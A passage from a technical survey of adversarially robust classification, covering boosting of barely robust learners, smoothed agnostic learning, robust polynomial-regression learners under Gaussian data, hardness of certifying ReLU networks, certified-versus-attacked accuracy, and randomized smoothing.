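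Smoothing increases the loss of radius. For an algorithm with γ = 3.4 and a tolerance of 0.1, training robustly and smoothing gives a guarantee at r/3.74, while bagging gives one at r/3.4.

Voting cannot recover the radius lost in training. In the example with points at −1 and +1, a training algorithm with γ = 2 may return the threshold 0.5 on every subsample that contains both points, and this threshold fails at r = 0.8. The vote then also has its threshold at 0.5, however many classifiers vote.

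With noisy labels, the training algorithm would have to make no more mistakes at radius r/γ than the best member of F makes at radius r. For halfspaces under ℓ2 perturbations, this is intractable for every γ, by the earlier reduction from finding cliques. The difficulty is in the training step, and neither a larger sample nor a small tolerance removes it.

### Boosting a learner that is rarely robust

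In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) start from a different kind of imperfect learner, one that has low ordinary error but is robust at r on only a small fraction β of the points. They turn it into a learner that is robust at r/2 on almost all points, so γ = 2. Ashtiani and colleagues classify this as the case τ = 1.

The method trains a sequence of classifiers, each on the points where no earlier classifier is robust at r. It labels an input z using the first classifier in the sequence that gives a constant answer within r/2 of z.

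Suppose the adversary moves x to a point z at most r/2 away. A classifier that is constant within r of x is also constant within r/2 of z, so it labels z unless an earlier classifier does. An earlier classifier labels z only if it is constant on a ball around z that contains x, so it gives z the same label as x. The adversary therefore can't make a classifier mislabel z if that classifier is correct at x.

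Each round covers at least a fraction β of the remaining points. With β = 0.1, 44 rounds leave less than 1% uncovered. The ordinary errors of the 44 classifiers add up, so each must be below about 0.02% to keep their total below another 1%.

The factor of 2 is less of a concession than it appears, because every robust learner yields a barely robust one at twice the radius. Let h be robust at r/2 on almost all points, and let g be the classifier that outputs +1 at z exactly when h outputs +1 somewhere within r/2 of z. If h is robust on a positive point x, then h labels the midpoint between x and any z within r of x as +1, so g is correct throughout the ball of radius r around x. If h is robust on a negative point, g outputs −1 at that point. So g has low ordinary error and is robust at r on almost all positive points. Reversing the signs gives a classifier with low ordinary error that is robust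 at r on almost all negative points, and at least one of the two is robust at r on nearly half of the data.

The method must check whether a classifier is constant on a ball, both when it selects training points and whenever it labels an input. This is easy for halfspaces, but for quadratic classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations only an approximate check is practical, and using one would increase the loss of radius.

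### Competing under random noise

Smoothed agnostic learning tests the competitor with random noise instead of an adversary. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, a paper first presented in 2024, define

opt_σ = the minimum over f in F of Pr[ f(x + σz) ≠ y ],

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The learner must output a classifier with ordinary error at most opt_σ + ε. It is judged only on unperturbed points, so this guarantee gives no protection against an adversary. At σ = 0, the definition reduces to ordinary agnostic learning.

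A competitor that is robust to an adversary also withstands a good deal of random noise. For a halfspace, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. If the halfspace is robust at r = 0.1 on some point under ℓ2 perturbations, noise with σ = 0.043 changes its output there with probability at most 1%. With 784 pixels, the typical noise vector has length 1.2, twelve times the adversary's limit, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is usually much smaller.

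For a classifier that depends on only k directions in the input space, σ can be of order r/√(k·log(1/ε)). At this noise level, opt_σ is at most OPT_r + ε. A smoothed learner therefore also competes with the best robust classifier, but the guarantee covers only the learner's ordinary error.

The learning algorithm fits a degree-D polynomial p to the labels by minimizing the average of |p(x) − y|, which is a linear program with about n^D variables. It then outputs the sign of p(x) − t, with the threshold t that gives the fewest training mistakes.

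To see why noise helps, let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + σz) over z. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and for some data no polynomial of low degree can follow the jump. Averaging turns the jump into a smooth ramp whose width is proportional to σ. For labels of ±1,

|f̄(x) − y| = 2·Pr[ f(x + σz) ≠ y ],

so the best f̄ has an average distance of 2·opt_σ from the labels. If a polynomial of degree D is within ε of f̄ on average, the fitted polynomial has an average distance of at most 2·opt_σ + ε, ignoring sampling error. A threshold chosen at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies x with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best threshold therefore has error at most opt_σ + ε/2.

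The polynomial's degree determines how much data and computation the learner needs, and the degree depends on how often the data contain extreme values. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) improves the original bounds. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) covers bit strings, where the noise flips each bit with probability σ.

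| Source | Inputs | Classifiers | Exponent of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Tails as light as a Gaussian's | k directions, boundary of Gaussian surface area Γ | Polynomial in kΓ/(σε) |
| Koehler and Wu | Tails lighter than exponential | k directions | Polynomial in k·log(1/ε)/σ² |
| Koehler and Wu | Exponential tails | k directions | Exponential in k·log(1/ε)/σ, up to logarithms |
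| Kou and Meka | Bit strings with Gaussian-like tails | Halfspaces | Polynomial in 1/(σε) |

Gaussian surface area measures the size of the decision boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density. Koehler and Wu show that the bound doesn't have to depend on it, and they replace 1/ε in the exponent with its logarithm. Their result for exponential tails answers a question Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open.

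If the data lie in a ball of radius 1, the exponential part of the running time no longer depends on n. Chandrasekaran and colleagues apply this to intersections of k halfspaces, which output +1 only where all k halfspaces do. Their learner has ordinary error at most OPT_r + ε, and the exponent in its running time is polynomial in (log k)/(rε). The best earlier agnostic algorithm had an exponent polynomial in k/(rε), so for 100 halfspaces the factor that depends on k falls from 100 to about 4.6.

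For a single halfspace, Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, show that polynomial fitting is close to the best possible method among statistical query algorithms. The known upper bound is n to the power of log(1/ε)/σ², up to smaller factors. They prove a lower bound with an exponent of order

1/(σ + ε)² + log(1/ε),

even when the inputs are Gaussian. (A stray minus sign in the printed theorem inverts the first term.) For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two exponents are about 460 and 87, ignoring constants and logarithms.

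The proof shows that when polynomial fitting fails, all efficient statistical query algorithms fail too. If no polynomial of degree D approximates f̄ well enough, linear programming duality gives labels for Gaussian inputs that f̄ predicts better than chance but that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree D. When the relevant direction is hidden among n dimensions, a statistical query learner needs about n^D queries, or correspondingly high precision, to distinguish these labels from random ones.

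Diakonikolas and Kane also show that richer classes are no harder than this when the inputs are Gaussian. In that case, polynomial fitting works for every class with an exponent of order log(1/ε)/σ², however many relevant directions the class has.

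## Gaussian and log-concave data: keeping the full radius

Polynomial fitting competes well with classifiers tested under random noise, but its output is not protected against an adversary. When the inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, the method can be extended to keep the full radius, even with noisy labels. Lange and Vasilyan did this for halfspaces in 2025, and Lange and colleagues did it in November 2026 for every classifier with small boundary volume at all radii.

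The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so any decision boundary has inputs close to it, and only a constant classifier can have zero robust error. The γ-approximate definition therefore requires almost nothing of a learner on Gaussian data. Both papers instead bound the ordinary error and the boundary volume at r separately.

Small robust error requires both to be small. If a perturbation changes the answer at x, either the old answer or the new one is wrong, so every point that adds to the boundary volume also adds to the robust error. Combined with the earlier upper bound, this gives

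max(ordinary error, boundary volume) ≤ robust error ≤ ordinary error + boundary volume.

### Why a fitted polynomial can be fragile

Polynomial regression fits a polynomial p to the labels and outputs the sign of p(x) − t for some threshold t. It also works well when the competitor f has boundary volume at most Kr for every r. Averaging f over Gaussian noise of size σ then changes it by about Kσ on average, because the noise rarely moves a point across the boundary. With σ = ε/K, the change is about ε, and a polynomial of degree about K²/ε² can approximate the averaged function. The running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

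The robustness of f thus makes learning fast, but the learned classifier need not be robust. Regression controls only the average distance between p and the labels, so p may cross the threshold in many thin regions that contain few inputs. An adversary needs only one such region near x to change the prediction.

Lange and Vasilyan give the product of 1/ε² coordinates as an example of a fragile polynomial that regression could return. For ε = 0.1 this is a product of 100 coordinates, which changes sign whenever one coordinate crosses zero. The probability that a given coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero is 0.8%, but the probability that at least one of the 100 does is 55%. The product's boundary volume at r = 0.01 is therefore 0.55, compared with at most 0.008 for a halfspace.

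### Correcting the output for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan assume that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution with mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and tails as light as a Gaussian's. Their method relies on the local noise sensitivity of a classifier f,

φ(x) = Pr[ f(x + 10rz) ≠ f(x) ],

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. After training, a local corrector estimates φ(x) for each input and reverses the answer if the estimate exceeds 0.8.

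Suppose φ(x) is at most 0.1, and let x′ be any point within r of x. The noise is ten times larger than the distance between the points, so moving its center from x to x′ changes the probability of any event by at most 0.05. Therefore, at most 15% of the noisy copies of x′ get an answer other than f(x). If f(x′) = f(x), then φ(x′) is at most 0.15 and the corrector keeps the answer. If f(x′) ≠ f(x), then φ(x′) is at least 0.85 and the corrector reverses it. In both cases the final answer at x′ is f(x), so every point in the ball of radius r around x gets the same label. Small errors in the estimates do not affect the argument.

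A user can run the same test on any single input. If the estimate is at most 0.1, no perturbation of size r changes the answer for that input.

For the corrector to work, the trained classifier must have a small average φ and few isolated points, meaning points with φ above 0.8. A small average limits the share of points with φ above 0.1, which is at most ten times the average. Isolated points must be few because reversing their labels may add errors. Halfspaces meet both conditions because their average φ is at most 60r and φ never exceeds ½, since at least half of the noise vectors point away from the boundary.

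Lange and Vasilyan add both conditions to the regression as convex constraints on p. They replace φ(x) with the average of |p(x) − p(x + 10rz)|/2. They limit isolation by bounding the average of 10·max(0, φ(x) − 0.6), a function that is at least 1 wherever φ(x) is 0.7 or more.

A random threshold t then gives small error, small noise sensitivity and little isolation on average. Perhaps no single t achieves all three, but some weighted mixture of four thresholds does. To get one deterministic classifier, the learner cuts the space into four parallel slabs in a random direction and uses a different threshold in each.

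The result has error at most opt + O(ε), where opt is the ordinary error of the best halfspace, and boundary volume O(r + ε). The running time of n^Õ(1/ε²) matches, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a statistical query lower bound for learning halfspaces without robustness. To reduce the boundary volume to order r, the learner must set ε to about r, which takes time n^Õ(1/r²).

The theorem also requires ε ≥ n^(−1/7), because randomly oriented slabs divide the relevant sets in the right proportions only in high dimension. For 784-pixel images, ε must be at least 0.39, and an ε of 0.1 requires at least ten million coordinates.

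### A thin band defeats the corrector

The corrector relies on halfspaces having no isolated points, but an intersection of just two halfspaces can have many. Lange and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs +1 in the band between two parallel hyperplanes r/100 apart and −1 outside it. Noise of size 10r almost always moves a point out of the band, so the corrector reverses every label inside it and leaves a constant classifier.

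A wider band shows the drawback more clearly. With r = 0.1 and a band of width 0.1 around the origin, a noisy copy of a point in the band stays inside with probability at most 4%. The corrector therefore erases the band, which contains 4% of all Gaussian inputs. Yet the band classifier belongs to a robust class, because its boundary is two hyperplanes and its boundary volume is at most 1.6r at every r.

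Less noise would preserve the band, but the correction argument needs noise several times larger than r. Constraining isolation during training doesn't help either, because when r is much larger than ε, every classifier within ε of the original thin band has too many isolated points.

### Adding a coordinate for distance

Lange and colleagues drop the corrector and directly control the range of the polynomial p on each ball of radius r. The labels are 0 and 1, and p is rounded at a threshold t chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The rounded classifier's output can change within r of x only if t lies between the minimum and maximum of p on the ball around x. The classifier's expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average, over x, of the maximum minus the minimum.

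A limit on this average would be a convex constraint on p, but checking it means maximizing a polynomial over a ball. This is easy for quadratics under the ℓ2 norm but NP-hard for the high degrees that regression needs. A limit on the slope of p everywhere would be easier to check, but p must rise steeply at the boundary to approximate a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

Their solution is to fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The predictor is Q(x, 0). For positive a, Q(x, a) should be an upper bound on the predictor within distance a of x, and Q(x, −a) should be a lower bound. The learner enforces this through the constraint

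‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

In words, a small step in a raises Q at least as much as any step of the same length in x can.

To see why this is enough, take any x′ within r of x and follow the straight line from (x, r) to (x′, 0). As a falls from r to 0 at speed 1, x moves at speed at most 1. The rate of change of Q along the line is at most ‖∇ₓQ‖ − ∂Q/∂a, which is never positive, so Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). Following the line from (x, −r) to (x′, 0) gives the matching lower bound:

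Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

Two evaluations of Q thus bound the predictor on the whole ball, with no maximization.

For example, let x be a single number and let Q(x, a) be the probability that a standard Gaussian is below 10(x + a). Q is not a polynomial, but it satisfies the constraint with equality. At x = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the lower bound is Q(0.3, −0.1) = 0.977. A classifier that outputs 1 wherever Q(x, 0) exceeds a threshold below 0.977 therefore outputs 1 everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

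In idealized form, the learner minimizes the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| subject to the gradient constraint and to

average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) ≤ a constant times Kr.

The data contain labels only at a = 0 and don't include how far any input lies from the boundary. The learner doesn't need these distances, because any Q that meets the constraints gives valid bounds.

A good solution can be built from any classifier f in the class. For positive a, let B(x, a) be 1 if f outputs 1 somewhere within a of x. For negative a, let it be 1 only if f outputs 1 everywhere within |a| of x. Then B(x, 0) = f(x), and the average of B(x, r) − B(x, −r) equals the boundary volume of f at r. Averaging B over Gaussian noise makes it differentiable, and the result satisfies the gradient constraint.

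Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing this lifting method and the argument they use to divide the space during rounding. Lifting is an older technique that researchers in image processing use to turn geometric constraints into convex ones.

### Allowing small violations

Truncating the smoothed B at degree D gives a polynomial that may slightly violate the gradient constraint. The learner therefore requires only that the average squared violation be tiny. A small average alone is not enough for the path argument, because the path might cross a small region where the violation is large.

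The learner deals with this by averaging Q over Gaussian noise of size σ to get a smoother polynomial P. Let V(x) be the average squared violation of Q at noisy copies of (x, 0). Neighboring points have overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so V(x) also limits the violation of P nearby. Throughout the ball, and for every a between −r and r, that violation is at most

√V(x) · e^(r²/σ²).

If V(x) is at most e^(−2r²/σ²), the violation is at most 1. Each path takes time r, so the bounds on the predictor become P(x, r) + r and P(x, −r) − r. The program makes the average of V so small that V(x) exceeds e^(−2r²/σ²) for at most a fraction Kr/4 of inputs.

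This requirement determines the degree. Smoothing adds an error of about Kσ, so σ must be about ε/K. The squared violation left by the cutoff shrinks roughly like e^(−σ²D/2), and it has to fall below e^(−2r²/σ²), so D must grow like r²/σ⁴. Together with the 1/σ² that ordinary regression needs, this gives

D = Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

and the running time is n^O(D). For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 100 and 1 at r = 0.01, 100 and 100 at r = 0.1, and 100 and 2,500 at r = 0.5. When Kr is at most of order ε, robustness adds only constants and logarithms to the exponent.

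### Three thresholds and 24 cuts

The remaining step is to choose a threshold. By Markov's inequality, at least four fifths of all thresholds keep both the error and the boundary volume within ten times their averages. This is good enough when the best classifier makes no errors, but with noisy labels it could multiply the error by ten.

Each threshold has an error and a share of inputs whose bounds contain it. A weighted mixture of at most three thresholds can match the averages of both quantities over all thresholds.

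Lange and colleagues cut the space into parallel strips and assign one of the three thresholds to each strip. Choosing a threshold at random for each input would destroy robustness, because neighboring points could get different thresholds. Each threshold must receive its share of six sets, which are the errors and the uncertain inputs of each of the three thresholds. Theorems on necklace splitting, which concern dividing a string of colored beads fairly with few cuts, show that 24 cuts are enough. This works in any dimension, so the condition ε ≥ n^(−1/7) is no longer needed.

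The final classifier has error at most opt_K + O(ε), where opt_K is the smallest ordinary error in the class. Its boundary volume at the same radius r is O(Kr). Setting ε = Kr therefore gives a robust error of at most opt_K + O(Kr), and the running time is n^Õ(1/r²).

### Which classes have a small K

Lange and colleagues calculate K for several classes. The exponents below omit constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds apply to statistical query learners, including non-robust ones.

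| Class | K, up to a constant | Exponent of n for any r ≤ 1/K | Lower bound on the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | 1 | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √log m | (log m)/ε⁴ | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε⁴ | m²/ε² |
| Convex sets | n^(1/4) | √n/ε⁴ | √n/log n + 1/ε² |

Adding up the boundary volumes of m hyperplanes gives K ≤ 0.8m, or 80 for m = 100. Intersections have a much smaller bound because their boundary volume depends on the largest of m Gaussian variables, whose density is at most of order √log m (√log m is about 2.1 for m = 100). For convex sets, K grows with the dimension n, so the running time is exponential in roughly √n. The lower bound shows that statistical query learners cannot avoid this.

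The table has no row for general quadratic classifiers. *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials* (2009) proves that a polynomial threshold function of degree d has Gaussian surface area at most d/√(2π), which is about 0.8 for quadratics. But this bound doesn't give a value for K, because surface area only describes the boundary volume as r shrinks to zero, and K must work at every r.

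A short calculation shows that K is bounded for all quadratic classifiers, in any dimension. Let q(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c, and let λ be the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of A. If a perturbation of length at most r changes the sign of q, then |q(x)| ≤ r‖∇q(x)‖ + λr², so at least one of these inequalities holds:

|q(x)| ≤ 2λr², or |q(x)| ≤ 2r‖∇q(x)‖.

Along the eigenvector for λ, q is a parabola with leading coefficient ±λ, so it is within 2λr² of zero only on a set of length at most 4r. A one-dimensional Gaussian has density at most 0.4, so the inequality with λ holds with probability at most 1.6r.

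The proof for the inequality with the gradient uses another Gaussian point Y and the closed curve x·cos θ + Y·sin θ. Every point on this curve has the same Gaussian distribution as x. Along the curve, q is a trigonometric polynomial of degree 2 with at most four complex roots. Its slope can exceed M times its value only near a root, and does so on at most a fraction 5.1/M of the curve. At x, the slope along the curve is at least 0.67‖∇q‖ with probability ½ over the random choice of Y. Taking M ≈ 1/(3r) bounds the probability of the inequality by about 30r.

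The total is below 32r, so K ≤ 32 for every quadratic classifier, though K is probably much smaller. The theorem of Lange and colleagues therefore gives a learner for quadratic classifiers that handles noisy labels and runs in time n^Õ(1/ε⁴). The ellipsoid learner also keeps the full radius for quadratics under ℓ2 perturbations, but it needs clean labels.

### What the learner pays instead of radius

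The unspecified constant in O(Kr) is large. The 24 cuts alone can contribute 24 × 0.8r, or about 19r. Tolerating small violations of the gradient constraint can add 6r, of which 2r comes from widening the bounds on the predictor and 4r from inputs where P(x, r) falls below P(x, −r). The upper bound on the boundary volume is then above 0.25 at r = 0.01, and at r = 0.04 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

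This constant can also be described as a radius factor. If the learner guarantees a boundary volume of CKr at radius r, then running it at r/C guarantees a boundary volume of Kr at radius r/C. One can therefore state the result as γ = 1 with C times the boundary volume, or as γ = C with no increase. Either way, the loss does not grow with the dimension, unlike the √log n factor in the first learner for quadratic classifiers.

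Running time is a more serious drawback. For K = 1, ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, an exponent of 100 already means about 10^289 steps. The output is also improper, consisting of up to 25 strips, each with a high-degree PTF, even when the best competitor is a single halfspace.

The guarantee is for ℓ2 perturbations. The path argument also works in the ℓ∞ norm if the constraint uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. But a halfspace with equal weights then has a boundary volume of up to 0.8√n·r, so K would be about 22 for 784 pixels. Even if the rest of the proof carried over, the exponent K²/ε² would grow in proportion to n.

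Learning this class requires some assumption about the distribution. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over exponentially many points, all far apart. Any labeling of these points is robust, because each label can extend to a ball around its point. A learner can't predict the label of a point it hasn't seen, so it needs exponentially many examples.

The data may not have to be Gaussian, however. Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose log-density curves downward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. The extension needs only labeled examples, not a formula for the density, but it depends on a polynomial approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag have announced.

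### Proper learners

Proper learning is a simpler way to get robustness. Under Gaussian data, any halfspace has boundary volume at most 0.8r for every r, so a learner that outputs a halfspace does not need to know r in advance. The bound has no extra ε term and no unspecified constant.

When Lange and Vasilyan published their learner, the best proper learner for Gaussian data took time n^O(1/ε⁴). *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) reduces this to n^O(1/ε²), matching the best known bound for improper polynomial regression. This makes the corrector unnecessary for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs. The paper also gives a proper learner for Boolean functions of m halfspaces. Its running time has an exponent of n of order m²·log(1/ε)/ε², plus an additional term that depends only on m and ε, and its output has boundary volume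 at most 0.8mr. These learners compete only with their own class, whose best error may be larger than opt_K.

For halfspaces, accepting a constant error factor makes the running time polynomial. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) gives a proper learner with ordinary error at most C · opt + ε for some universal constant C. It runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε and works for every log-concave distribution that has a density. Earlier polynomial-time learners with this kind of guarantee needed either Gaussian data or a hyperplane through the origin.

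The difficult case is a halfspace that cuts off only a small fraction p of the inputs. Zheng's learner finds a region where both labels are common and that contains a fraction of the inputs proportional to p. Restricting the data to this region can multiply the noise rate by about 1/p. But once the learned halfspace is accurate enough there, it disagrees with the best halfspace only about p times as often over all inputs as it does within the region. The two factors cancel, so the learned halfspace is also accurate outside the region.

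Zheng bounds only ordinary error, but robustness at the full radius follows because the output is a halfspace. A log-concave distribution with variance 1 in every direction has density at most 1 when projected onto any line, so every halfspace has boundary volume at most 2r. The robust error is then at most C · opt + ε + 2r. This is consistent with the earlier hardness result for proper learners with a constant error factor, which concerns arbitrary distributions.

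## Checking and repairing a classifier that is already trained

Several of the learners above keep more of the radius because they can choose a classifier that is easy to certify. Someone who buys or downloads a trained network has to work with that network, either trying to certify the radius at which it is robust or using it to build a more robust classifier. Both usually lose some of the radius, and for neural networks the loss in certification can be unlimited.

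### A semidefinite attack on two-layer networks

Awasthi and colleagues adapt their relaxation for quadratics to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Since max(0, t) = ½(|t| + t), attacking such a network at x means finding a z in the cube that maximizes

Σ |a_j·(x + z)| − Σ |b_j·(x + z)| + a linear function of z.

The vectors a_j belong to hidden units whose output weights favor the adversary, and the b_j belong to the others.

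In the added terms, each |t| is the maximum of yt over y between −1 and 1, so introducing one such y_j per unit turns their sum into a quadratic made of products of y's and z's. The relaxation replaces all these variables with vectors, as before. It handles the subtracted terms with linear constraints, where z_i is replaced by u_i·u_0, the mean of the rounded coordinate. If the optimum is negative, the network is robust at r.

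The rounding has to treat z and the y_j differently, because z may leave the cube but each y_j must stay between −1 and 1. The attack therefore divides the random part of each y_j by a factor of order √log m, where m is the number of added terms, and multiplies the random part of z by the same factor, so the products of y's and z's keep their averages.

The guarantee fails because of the subtracted terms. In the relaxation, these terms depend only on the means of the coordinates, but random variation around those means raises the average of |b_j·(x + ẑ)|, and nothing limits the increase. Awasthi and colleagues can bound γ only under conditions on the solution of the semidefinite program, and they call these conditions unsatisfactory.

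The relaxation can fail badly on a network with one input. Let f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.1, which has two identical hidden units with opposite output weights. It equals 0.1 everywhere, so it has no adversarial example at any radius. At x = 0 the adversary's objective is ½|z| − ½|z| − 0.1. The relaxation allows a vector of length r perpendicular to u_0, which makes the added term r/2 and the subtracted term zero. Its optimum is r/2 − 0.1, which is positive for every r above 0.2. Beyond that radius the method can neither certify the network nor find an adversarial example.

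### The test on handwritten digits

Awasthi and colleagues tested the semidefinite attack in 2019 on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network had 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs. They trained it adversarially at r = 0.3 with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss and then pulls it back into the cube. They sorted the test images by whether PGD could still fool the trained network, and ran the semidefinite attack on samples from both groups. They repeated the test at r = 0.01.

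| Radius | Images | Semidefinite attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 random images on which PGD had succeeded | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 random images on which PGD had failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | All 138 images on which PGD had succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | The 100 least clear-cut images on which PGD had failed | 45 |

At r = 0.3, about 30% of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example did have one. The true share may be higher, because the attack that found these examples targeted only the network's second choice of digit, not the other eight.

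Each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. At that rate, checking the 1,100 images at r = 0.3 takes 61 hours, and checking all 10,000 MNIST test images against all nine wrong digits would take 208 days.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of γ in practice. To keep the rounded perturbations within 0.3, Awasthi and colleagues solved the program at 7% of that radius, or 0.021. A negative optimum would have certified robustness only at 0.021, a radius smaller by a factor of about 14.

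### No approximation in the worst case

The robust radius of a network at x is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Under the ℓ1 norm, distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 robust radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons.

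The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that every element belongs to a chosen set. A simple ReLU network can encode this problem. It has one input per set, all starting at 0, and changes its answer when every element belongs to some set whose input is at least 1. ReLU units can compute the necessary maxima and minima because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The smallest attack raises one input to 1 for each set in the smallest cover, so its ℓ1 size is the number of sets in that cover.

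Later work leads to a stronger conclusion, even for two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a link between two-layer networks and zonotopes, which are shapes formed by adding line segments. The zonotope formed from the segments between −a_j and a_j lies inside the one formed from the segments between −b_j and b_j exactly when

Σ |a_j·z| ≤ Σ |b_j·z| for every z.

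Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-hard, so deciding whether some z violates this inequality is NP-hard. The adversary's objective contains the same two sums, and we can choose a network for which the objective at x = 0 is the left sum minus the right sum minus a small constant. If the inequality always holds, no perturbation of any size fools the network. If some z violates it, a large enough multiple of z makes the difference between the sums exceed the constant, and that multiple fools the network.

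An attack with any finite γ could distinguish these two cases. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack on two-layer ReLU networks has a finite γ, even if γ is allowed to grow quickly with the dimension. For quadratic classifiers, but not for these networks, γ is of order √log n. Any useful bound for networks requires assumptions about their weights.

### Certified and attacked radii in practice

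Trained networks are usually easier to certify than these constructions. Fast-Lin, an algorithm by Weng and colleagues, replaces each ReLU unit with a pair of linear bounds. If the input t of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

u·t/(u − l) ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l).

Combining these bounds layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on the network's score, and the formula for halfspaces gives the minimum of that bound over the ball. For the network with two identical hidden units, this minimum is 0.1 − r/2, so Fast-Lin also certifies no radius above 0.2.

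On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed certified radii more than 10,000 times faster than exact ones, but the radii were two to three times smaller. Exact computation is impractical for larger networks, so researchers compare the certified radius with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds; the true robust radius lies between the two. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) made this comparison on ten MNIST images, using linear programs for the certificates and PGD for the attacks. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained using certificates.

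Training can thus make a network easier to certify, much as the learner for quadratics chooses a classifier with enough margin for the relaxation. Some designers build this into the architecture by restricting every layer so that the network's score never changes by more than the distance its input moves. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz, and for two classes a score of 0.3 immediately certifies a radius of 0.3.

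Papers from 2026 mostly report accuracy at fixed radii, so they show the gap in accuracy rather than radius. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that the best network on CIFAR-10 classifies 74% of images correctly under attack after training on 300 million generated images, but this accuracy is not certified. At a Euclidean radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, the highest certified accuracy listed in a table in *LipNeXt* (2026) is 49.0%, from a network that classifies 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly. The 74% is for ℓ∞ rather than Euclidean perturbations, so the difference between 74% and 49% only loosely indicates the gap.

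Certificates cover few images at larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) raises certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 2 from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.4% to 24.8% on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Even for small perturbations, the method's accuracy under attack is well above its certified accuracy, though this comparison also mixes ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ2 certificates.

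*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also improve certified training for ordinary ReLU networks by having them imitate adversarially trained ones. However, Lipschitz designs still have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that doubling the training set adds only about 5 percentage points.

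### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more robust without looking inside it. To answer at x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, queries the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), *Backdoors in ML*, state the main theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the most common label has probability p under the noise, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

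R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed answer. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most t.

The worst case for this theorem is a halfspace, because among all regions that contain a noisy copy of x with probability p, that probability falls fastest for a halfspace as x moves away. Moving x a distance s directly away from the halfspace reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which reaches ½ at s = R. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58.

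In practice, p must be estimated from a finite number of queries. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 3.81σ. With a million copies, R rises only to 4.35σ.

A certified Euclidean radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n, because the corners of an n-dimensional cube are √n times as far from its center as its faces are. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.58 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level on the usual 256-level scale.

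Other kinds of noise do not remove the factor √n. Suppose the noise is uncorrelated between coordinates and has standard deviation s in each. The average of the n coordinates then has standard deviation s/√n. Consider a classifier that compares this average with a threshold r/2 above its value at x. If s is below r√n/20, then by Chebyshev's inequality at least 99% of the noisy copies of x fall below the threshold. After the adversary raises every coordinate by r, at least 99% fall above it. So a 99% majority cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius of r unless s is at least r√n/20.

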